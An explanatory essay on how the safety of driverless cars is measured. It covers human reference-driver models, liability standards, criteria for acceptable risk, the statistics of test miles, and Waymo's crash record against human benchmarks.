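| 20 m | Keeps its speed until the gap is 11 m, then brakes at 7.6 m/s² | Brakes at 4 m/s² |
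| 9 m | Brakes at 7.6 m/s² and still hits the other car | Brakes at 4 m/s² at first |

Most passengers would consider the Fuzzy Safety Model the more careful driver, but its check on sideways movement is very sensitive. At a gap of 42 metres, two cars of ordinary length have about 9 seconds before one has passed the other. If they are 1.6 metres apart sideways, a drift of 0.2 metres per second is enough to trigger braking. Drivers often drift that fast within their lane without meaning to leave it.

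### The models against real near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each case, another car cut in abruptly and the driver avoided it by braking. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from video and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

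Model 1 braked in 34 cases and was later than the human driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds. It crashed three times. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed and braked before the human in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five cases it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a car still two lanes away.

Olleja and colleagues trace model 1's three crashes to its fixed reaction time. In each crash, the other car moved sideways quickly. A person reacts faster to a car that swerves than to one that drifts, but the model always takes 1.15 seconds. An ADS could therefore pass a comparison with model 1 and still crash where an ordinary driver would not. The Fuzzy Safety Model, by contrast, brakes at movements that even a careful driver would ignore, so it may class a crash as preventable when no human could have prevented it.

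The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers chose cases in which the human had avoided a crash. This probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events they sampled from were crashes. They also left out cases with distracted drivers and drivers who steered away. On the other hand, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was more careful than average. A model of a careful and competent driver should have done at least as well as these people, and model 1 did not. But 38 cut-ins on American roads can't show how either model performs in the other situations the regulation covers.

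### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). No real person meets this description, because everyone sometimes looks in the mirror or at a road sign, so NIEON is a stricter comparison than the average driver.

Its main innovation is the timing of the response. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues at Waymo, 2024) argues that a single reaction time makes little sense outside a laboratory. In an experiment, the researcher starts a clock when a light comes on, but when a car ahead slows gradually, nobody can say exactly when to start the clock.

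They start instead from what the driver expects to happen. A driver normally believes that the car in the next lane will stay there. Evidence against this belief is surprising, and once enough has built up, the driver changes their mind and acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver initially puts the odds of a cut-in at 1 to 99. If the other car drifts slowly, each tenth of a second might bring evidence three times as likely under a cut-in as under normal driving. The odds then triple at each step, and a cut-in becomes more likely than not after five steps, or half a second. If the car swerves, the evidence might be ten times as likely, and the same point is reached after two steps. In both cases, the driver then still has to move their foot. This approach captures the difference between a drift and a swerve, which model 1 misses.

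Waymo uses a simpler version in practice. Analysts study recordings of real conflicts and mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it becomes unmistakable. The model predicts the response time from the time between those two moments, using a relationship fitted to human responses in crashes and near-crashes. The result depends partly on the analysts' judgement of what a driver would have expected.

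Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared NIEON with the company's ADS in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022). They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put each simulated driver in the place of the road user responding to somebody else's mistake.

| | Crashes prevented | Reduction in the risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
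| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's ADS | 75% | 93% |

NIEON's result suggests that constant attention alone would have prevented most of these crashes, so Waymo set itself a demanding comparison. The ADS's lead over NIEON is less certain, because one town has few fatal crashes and a difference of 12.5 percentage points probably amounts to about two of them. Waymo also built the ADS, the reference driver and the simulation. The study provides little evidence about crashes the ADS might cause, because someone else had already made the mistake in every case.

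NIEON is a good model of how a sober and attentive driver responds to a conflict, but it does not model the choices that led up to the conflict. The British draft principles also do not clearly distinguish attentive drivers from careful ones. They call for comparisons with human drivers to use data on people who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Someone who passes a school at exactly the speed limit at half past eight in the morning fits that description but may not be driving carefully.

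### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked hard, from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, before the impact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

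The comparison matters because a pedestrian's risk of injury rises steeply with the speed of impact. Waymo published the result without the calculation, but we can check it roughly from the speeds. Assuming that both drivers start at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) and brake at a steady 8 m/s², the car needs about 3.2 metres to slow to 6 mph, and the human driver covers about 1.2 metres while slowing to 14 mph. The human therefore started braking 2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, later. An ADS could plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person.

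The main objection is to the car's speed before the child appeared. NHTSA opened an investigation and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough, given how close it was to a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might well have slowed down on seeing all this.

Slowing down earlier could have made more difference than reacting faster. If the human driver takes 1 second to react, the child appears about 8.8 metres ahead, since the driver covers 7.6 metres before braking and 1.2 metres while braking before reaching the child. Approaching at 12 mph, the same driver would have covered 5.4 metres before braking and 1.8 metres while braking, stopping about 1.6 metres short of the child. By the same assumptions, Waymo's ADS could have stopped in time from about 16 mph.

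These sums treat the distance at which the child appeared as fixed and assume steady braking, though real braking is never perfectly steady. They also benefit from hindsight. A driver at 17 mph is already going slowly, and most parents on that street had probably driven past at least as fast without hitting anyone. Whether a careful driver would have chosen 12 mph depends on details such as the width of the road and how many children were on the pavement. Waymo's figure isn't evidence either way, because it only compares responses that begin when the child appears. The car may have responded better than a sober and attentive driver would have, but still have been going faster than a careful driver would have chosen to.

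### A human driver's duty of care

Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon University engineer who helped to test RSS's braking assumptions, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, want courts to apply the yardstick. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they propose holding an ADS to the duty of care a human driver owes other people. After each crash that an ADS causes, a court would consider what a reasonable, attentive and unimpaired person would have done in its place. If the ADS did less than that person would have to reduce the risk, the manufacturer would have to pay, as a negligent driver does now; otherwise, nobody would be liable for its driving.

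Koopman and Widen's proposal would change what an injured person has to prove. Under American product liability law, someone who blames the design of an ADS may have to show that it was defective, which can require expensive experts to study the software. Under the proposal, the claimant would only have to show that the car drove badly, for example by failing to stop for a person on a crossing, which a jury can judge without understanding a neural network.

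Koopman and Widen also object to judging a fleet only by its total harm. A fleet might cause fewer deaths overall and still kill more pedestrians, which would shift the risk onto people who gain little from the cars. If each crash is judged separately, the person who was hit has a claim however good the fleet's average is.

A manufacturer might object that if its cars prevent ten crashes and cause one that a reasonable driver would have avoided, it pays for the one and gets no credit for the ten. But human drivers are treated the same way, since thirty years without a crash don't excuse someone who runs a red light. A government can also sensibly require compensation for the victim and still allow the fleet to operate, because these are separate decisions. The objection is stronger if damages become large enough to keep a safer fleet off the road.

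The proposal could also be too lenient. An ADS with lidar can detect objects in the dark and in every direction at once, so a human standard might excuse a crash that the car could have avoided. Ordinary product liability claims could cover such cases if courts still allowed them alongside the new duty.

The biggest limitation of the duty of care is that a claim for damages normally requires somebody to have been hurt. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that made its cars pass school buses, so nobody would have had a reason to sue over it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new car on the road has no crash to examine either, although the prospect of lawsuits may make the manufacturer more cautious.

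Juries also disagree with one another, and because they know the outcome, they can easily believe that a reasonable driver would have foreseen the danger. In a case like the one in Santa Monica, the company's expert would present the modelled impact at 14 mph, and the family's expert would argue that nobody should drive at 17 mph past double-parked cars at drop-off time. The jury would have to decide how fast a reasonable person would have driven there, and manufacturers could use its answer only as a rough guide for other streets.

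## What counts as safe enough

Any fleet that drives enough miles will hurt someone, so whoever allows it onto the road has to decide how much harm to accept.

Engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The phrase comes from ISO 26262, an international standard on failures in vehicle electronics. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the definitions behind it. Risk combines the probability of physical injury with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts". ISO 26262 applies this to malfunctions, such as a brake controller that fails. ISO 21448 applies the same definition to cars in which nothing has broken but the sensors or the specification are not good enough, such as a car that drives into a flood because nobody wrote a requirement about floods.

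In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues make the absence of unreasonable risk the top claim of Waymo's safety case. They add that it requires public consensus on which risks are acceptable. The definition contains no number and doesn't settle whose judgement counts.

### Four criteria and one fleet

ISO 21448 lets a manufacturer choose a principle for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list the principles it names, including these three:

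- Positive risk balance means that the cars cause less harm overall than human driving does. People usually mean deaths, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends counting injuries too.
- "As low as reasonably practicable", the main criterion in Britain, means that the manufacturer keeps reducing a risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
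- "Globally at least as good", often known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, means that a new system is at least as safe as the comparable system already in use. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) words this more strictly and requires the new system to be better.

An example in ISO 21448 turns a principle into a numerical limit. An automatic emergency braking system sometimes brakes for no reason, and the vehicle behind may hit the car. The example requires false braking to happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people drive 3 trillion miles a year and have 2 million such collisions (invented figures), the system may brake wrongly at most once in 1.5 million miles. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance. They point out that the limit is strict because most false braking causes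 no crash, but also lenient because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision.

The same fleet can pass one criterion and fail another. Suppose human drivers in a city have 4 injury crashes per million miles. A company's current software has 1, and its new release has 1.5. A third of the new release's crashes come from one fault, misjudging cyclists at roundabouts, which engineers could fix in two weeks.

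| Criterion | Verdict on the new release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Passes | 1.5 is well below 4 |
| At least as good as the existing system | Depends on the comparison | Better than human drivers, worse than the current software |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fails | The company could remove a third of the crashes cheaply |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Probably fails | A regulator could treat the roundabout fault as a safety defect |

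The reverse can happen too. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars crash more than the mix of drivers they replace, so they fail on risk balance, but they have no specific defect to fix. American regulators look for such defects when they apply the test of unreasonable risk, and seldom act on a high crash rate alone, so this fleet might never face a recall.

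### The argument for early deployment

If a positive risk balance were enough, a car slightly safer than human drivers could go on the road at once. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the best-known case for this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). The argument runs:

1. Human drivers kill many people.
2. An ADS that is slightly safer than human drivers would kill fewer.
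3. An ADS improves faster when more cars use it.
4. Waiting until the cars are nearly perfect therefore costs lives.

Kalra and Groves modelled 500 possible futures, varying how fast people adopt self-driving cars, how fast those cars improve, and how much safer human-driven cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures for the United States.

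| | Introduce when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | By 2035 | From the start |
| Share of miles reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The result held beyond this pair. The study compared introducing cars when they are 10% safer with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all of them in the long term.

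### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is true, since more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. But human driving can also become safer. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), given to a committee of Congress, Koopman recommended investing in efforts to reduce impaired driving, increase seat belt use, improve roads and make public transport more attractive. Such measures reduce the benefit of deploying self-driving cars early, but they don't refute the argument, because a country can do both.

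The second premise is almost true by definition if we know the cars are slightly safer, but nobody can know that in advance. American drivers have about one fatal outcome per 74 million miles. A fleet that is 10% safer would average 0.9 over the same distance, too small a difference for any early record to reveal. Kalra acknowledged the problem and asked how anyone could tell that cars had reached a given level of safety before they were in wide use. A regulator who wants to be confident that the cars are safer at all will therefore have to ask for evidence that they are much safer.

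The comparison can also mislead when the safety gain comes from a technology other than the ADS. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same cars would be even safer with human drivers, so the ADS is increasing the risk even though the fleet has fewer deaths than the human average.

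An ADS that is safer per mile saves lives only if its rides replace more dangerous travel. Suppose a mile of human driving has a risk of 1 and a mile with a slightly safer ADS has a risk of 0.9. Suppose also that people would otherwise have travelled 15% of the fleet's miles by bus, at almost no risk, or not at all. Their earlier travel then carried a risk of about 0.85 for each mile they now ride, so the fleet has increased harm. Empty driving increases it further, and Waymo's Californian fleet drives almost two miles for every mile it carries someone.

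This objection is strong against a car that is 10% safer but much weaker against one that is 80% safer. If Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes is right, its cars would reduce injuries even if most of their miles were new trips. A fleet that mainly replaced drunk driving would reduce injuries by more than the average suggests.

The third premise, that deployment speeds up improvement, has some support. Groves argued in Mozes's *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives* (2017) that near-perfection may be extremely difficult to reach without wide deployment. One reason is that many road hazards are so rare that only a large fleet encounters most of them, though the fleet may not be prepared to handle them. Improvement isn't guaranteed, since a software update caused Waymo's school-bus fault. Koopman told Congress that fewer deaths were "an aspirational goal, not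 a certainty".

The model's main result depends only partly on this premise. In the two futures above, the cars become nearly perfect by 2035 with early deployment and by 2040 without it, so early deployment speeds up improvement by only about five years. Most of the difference in lives lost probably comes from people switching to safer cars 20 years earlier.

A bad crash could also set the technology back. Kalra warned that a backlash could halt the industry, and concluded that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Cruise suspended its service, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Waymo kept growing, which suggests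 that one terrible crash can end a company without stopping the technology.

Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, called the RAND analysis "deeply speculative" in Mozes's report. That is a fair criticism of the exact totals, which extend 50 years ahead, but the analysis is still a strong argument against demanding near-perfection. It doesn't show that 10% is the right threshold, because Kalra and Groves compared it only with much stricter ones. A threshold of 50% might add a few years of delay but avoid most of the problems with measurement and new trips.

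### Two fleets that beat the average

Suppose a fleet replaces all human drivers in a country and cuts road deaths from 40,000 a year to 20,000, but deaths among child pedestrians rise from 200 to 400. The fleet has an excellent risk balance, even though a child walking to school is in twice as much danger as before.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on who those children are. A child who walks to school may also ride in cars. If her total risk of dying on the road has fallen, her parents could reasonably accept the change. A child whose family can't afford the rides faces the extra danger without the added safety. A regulator would need to know how each group's total risk has changed, as well as how many pedestrians died.

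Koopman and Widen give the example of a fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They use it to show that a good average can hide an error that the company knows about and could fix. In this case, the fleet should be compared with the same fleet without the error, rather than with human drivers.

### Limits that an average cannot override

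Koopman and Widen accept that a fleet should cause less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions. They would add further requirements, three of which apply directly to these fleets:

- The cars must not shift risk onto vulnerable people, such as pedestrians, children or road workers.
- They must almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a human.
- The company must fix known dangerous behaviour, even if the fleet is safer overall.

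The second requirement follows from the duty of care they want courts to apply, under which a good overall record doesn't excuse a negligent crash. The third resembles what NHTSA already does when it seeks a recall for a specific fault. In Koopman's later essay, each requirement is a threshold, so a very good result on one can't make up for failing another.

Much of this case is a prediction about public opinion. Koopman imagines deaths falling from 40,000 to 10,000, with every victim a schoolchild on a crossing, and expects the headline about the children to get far more attention than the one about lives saved. He is probably right, but public anger doesn't prove that a fleet is unacceptable. Koopman and Widen also cite a survey in which people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. If regulators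 waited for that, many people would die in crashes that cars well short of that standard would have avoided. Fairness is the better reason for the first requirement, because people who gain nothing from the cars have grounds to complain if their own risk rises while others become safer.

A utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total effect on everyone's welfare, would reply that forbidding the first fleet means 20,000 more deaths a year. Those victims have families too, and their deaths matter just as much even though they are spread across thousands of ordinary crashes. A utilitarian would also fix the stop-sign error, because that saves lives. The two sides disagree only when a limit also does harm. Suppose a fleet prevents ten deaths a month, after subtracting one death a month caused by a known fault, and the repair takes three months. Taking the whole fleet off the road until then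 would result in 30 more deaths.

Regulators can often avoid that choice by restricting the cars only where the fault matters. California's freeway ban removed the danger Waymo's cars posed to freeway workers and kept most of whatever benefit the service brings, because the cars could still drive in cities. Where no such restriction is possible, the utilitarian has the stronger case if the fault is rare and the fleet's advantage is large and well established. A new fleet's advantage is usually less certain than the fault.

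The requirement not to shift risk is also hard to apply, because anyone who divides road users into small enough groups will find one whose risk has risen, if only by chance. A regulator would have to name the protected groups before seeing the data and decide how large an increase counts. Pedestrians and children are reasonable choices, but if the groups were as narrow as cyclists over 60 on a particular weekday, every fleet would fail for at least one of them.

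### The German Ethics Commission

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed, took a position between these views. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and car industry executives. The commission wrote that the authorities should license automated cars only if the cars promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If they do, unavoidable remaining risks do not rule the cars out, and introducing them may even be a moral duty. Kalra and Groves could agree with the commission up to this point.

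But the commission also put protecting individuals above all utilitarian considerations. It wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, and manufacturers to keep improving cars they had already sold where this was possible and reasonable. It also forbade offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable crash. It held that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this with vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest when they decide whether to have it.

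The commission applied that condition to how a car behaves in an emergency. If it were applied to whole fleets, it would exclude the fleet that doubles deaths among child pedestrians, at least if those children's total risk rises. But taken literally, the condition is too strict, because hardly any safety measure helps everyone equally. Seat belts, for example, do nothing for cyclists. A more workable version would require that nobody's risk rises noticeably, even if some people benefit much more than others.

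*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's regulation on automated vehicles both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Neither regulation makes clear how a manufacturer should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

Waymo uses both averages and principles to judge safety. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company considers before it releases new software. One compares predicted crash rates with those of human drivers, and another uses a reference driver. Others cover traffic rules, cars that stop where they shouldn't, and behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This is a sensible way to catch a fleet that does well on average but badly around children. But the paper leaves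 the targets for industry and regulators to agree, so an outsider can't tell how bad the results around cyclists would have to be to stop a release that improves the overall crash rate.

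## What miles on the road can show

A limit on harm is useful only if someone can measure whether a fleet keeps to it. The most direct way is to let the cars drive and count the crashes. This works within weeks for dented bumpers but takes much longer for deaths, because even human drivers kill somebody only about once in 90 million miles.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose deaths happen independently of one another, at a constant rate of R per mile. Over n miles the expected number of deaths is R × n, and the chance of having none is e^(−Rn), where e is about 2.718. A fleet whose true rate is R or worse therefore has at most that chance of a clean record. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below R, a company needs this chance to be no more than 1 − C, so it must drive

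n = −ln(1 − C) / R

miles without a death. The American rate in the usual example is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and n comes to 275 million miles. For 99% confidence it is 422 million. If one person dies along the way, the 95% requirement rises to about 435 million.

That would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. Cars that were 20% safer would still kill 0.87 people per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for the average driver. Because small counts vary a lot by chance, telling these rates apart takes about 5 billion miles by the standard approximation, and the safer cars would kill about 43 people over that distance. Even then, cars that really were 20% safer would fail the test about half the time. Raising their chance of passing to 80% takes about 11 billion miles.

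Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, because the test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles. Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. It can drive that much because it carries paying passengers, so the evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk for a long time.

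The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, called this "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Every software update changes the car, which puts that assumption in doubt.

### Starting from justified confidence

A company that has analysed and tested its car for years already has some evidence about how safe it is. Bayesian inference uses this evidence to estimate how probable a claim is before a test, then updates that probability with the result. Normally an assessor has to give a probability for every possible death rate before the test, but nobody has grounds for so much detail.

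*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires less of the assessor. The assessor commits to only one statement, for example "I am 90% confident that this car's death rate is at least a hundred times lower than the human rate". Many detailed sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the car after the test.

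In this example, the worst case is a 90% chance that the car's rate is exactly a hundredth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate. The odds in the car's favour are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death makes the bad possibility a little less likely, and the odds reach 19 to 1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the simple formula requires. The same calculation with other starting points gives:

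| Confidence before the test | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no miles at all, so that initial confidence must be based on evidence. The evidence could come from analysis of the design, from tests, or from an earlier version's record if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse. It can't come from the road-test miles themselves, because the assessor would then count them twice. A manufacturer that claims to be 90% sure its car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would need a great deal of support to convince most regulators.

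The advantage disappears once there are deaths. With 43 deaths, as in the example of a 20% improvement, conservative Bayesian inference requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as other methods. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the analysis, describes even the other methods' totals as "prohibitively high".

### Waymo's record to June 2026

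Waymo publishes the largest record of any driverless fleet in the United States on its Safety Hub website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the underlying counts.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
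|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These intervals allow for chance in Waymo's own crashes but treat the human figures as exact, which they are not. Chance alone clearly doesn't explain reductions this large, so any serious doubt has to be about the comparison between Waymo and human drivers.

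The counts include every crash in which another road user or object touched a Waymo car, whoever was to blame. They leave out cars that were legally parked, as police statistics do. The reductions differ a great deal between types of crash. For crashes with any reported injury, the hub gives these figures:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 |
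| One vehicle following another | 88 | 169 |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 |

The junction result is impressive because junctions include the unprotected left turn. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern without mileage data. Jang took the crash reports that all American ADS operators filed from 2021 to 2024, used a language model to sort them by type, and compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. This comparison can't show how often a fleet crashes, but it covers companies that publish no mileage. The turning result depends more on the language model than the single-vehicle result does, because the federal forms don't directly record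 which crashes were of this type.

Rear-end crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car from behind. For the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang calculated the ratio of those in which the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead to those in which it was hit from behind. The ratio was 0.12, compared with 1 for human drivers. The low ratio could also mean that driverless cars brake abruptly and surprise the drivers behind them. If so, one would expect them to be stopped unusually often in these crashes, but they were stopped in 52%, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This is only weak evidence against abrupt braking, because a car can brake sharply without stopping.

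### What the record shows about deaths

At least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but both count in any comparison that includes crashes regardless of blame.

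At the national rate for human drivers, about three people would die in 271 million miles. Two deaths over that distance are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, or from a tenth of the human rate to more than double it. The national figure also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes and acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for one.

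The record on serious injuries is better evidence. A fleet with at least 85% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone is unlikely to kill more people on the same streets, because serious-injury crashes and fatal crashes have similar causes. But this inference from injuries to deaths would fail if the ADS had a rare fault that was nearly always fatal.

### How a benchmark crash rate is built

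The expected numbers come from a benchmark, which is the human crash rate for comparable roads and types of crash. For Waymo's hub, analysts start with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeway driving. They then correct for unreported human crashes and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

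Each of these steps changes the answer. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo's analysts raise the human injury rate accordingly. They also count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, each has had one crash in 100 miles, but a count of crashes gives only one in 200. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a researcher who counts crashes makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which compares with human drivers as follows:

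| Benchmark | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo calculates it | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 2.09 | 68% |
| With both changes | 1.42 | 53% |

Comparing a count of crashes with a count of vehicles is a mistake. The correction for unreported crashes is reasonable but less certain, because it uses a national estimate and reporting rates in San Francisco may differ. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

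Location matters even more. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would lower the calculated reduction in injury crashes from 90% to 66%. This is why Waymo advises against using a national average.

Waymo's benchmark does not yet adjust for the time of day. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that human crash rates rise sharply between midnight and 4 am, when people drive only about 1.5% of their miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robotaxi fleet drives 10% of its miles in those hours and that the crash risk then is three times as high as at other times. Human drivers on the same schedule would crash about 17% more often than the ordinary benchmark predicts, so the benchmark would understate how safe the robotaxis are relative to human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano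 and colleagues combined state crash records with detailed traffic counts to calculate benchmarks by hour and day. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) presents this work as a way to make the comparison fairer.

The results also depend on how injuries are defined. For the broadest measure, Waymo counts a crash if anyone alleged even a minor injury. For serious injuries it relies on police reports, and when it can't get a report in time, it marks the case as unknown and leaves it out. Only three serious-injury crashes were counted, so if two more had been missed, including them would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

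Finally, the benchmark includes all drivers, even drunk and distracted ones. Waymo explains that nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But if careful drivers crash about half as often as the average, as in the earlier invented example, Waymo's cars would still have about 66% fewer injury crashes than careful drivers.

### Independent analyses and insurance claims

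The strongest outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It covers about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. In those years companies had to report even scrapes that a private driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

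The 68% reduction depends partly on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would report. Jang gave a language model written criteria for the same decision, and the model classed 27% of a similar set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count of 64 crashes rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 61%.

IIHS also found large differences between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes and gives more weight to the riskier parts of the city. Both results can be right if Waymo's cars there have many minor crashes and few serious ones. Passengers may reasonably care more about the injury figure, though people whose parked vehicles are damaged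 may not.

Empty cars also skew injury comparisons. A human-driven car always carries someone who could get hurt, but about half of driverless crashes involve an empty vehicle. In the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those involving an ADS injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for ADS vehicles with passengers, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference. If the same proportions applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, a fleet that always carried someone would have had about 285, and the reduction would be about 72%. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed.

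Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is good evidence that the improvement doesn't come entirely from empty seats, but it doesn't show that the reduction in injuries would have been as large with full cars.

Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims against human drivers, and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This largely rules out the possibility that the robotaxi fleet looks safe only because its cars are new and have automatic emergency braking. The study is not independent, because Waymo took part in it, but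 an insurer has its own reasons to get claim rates right.

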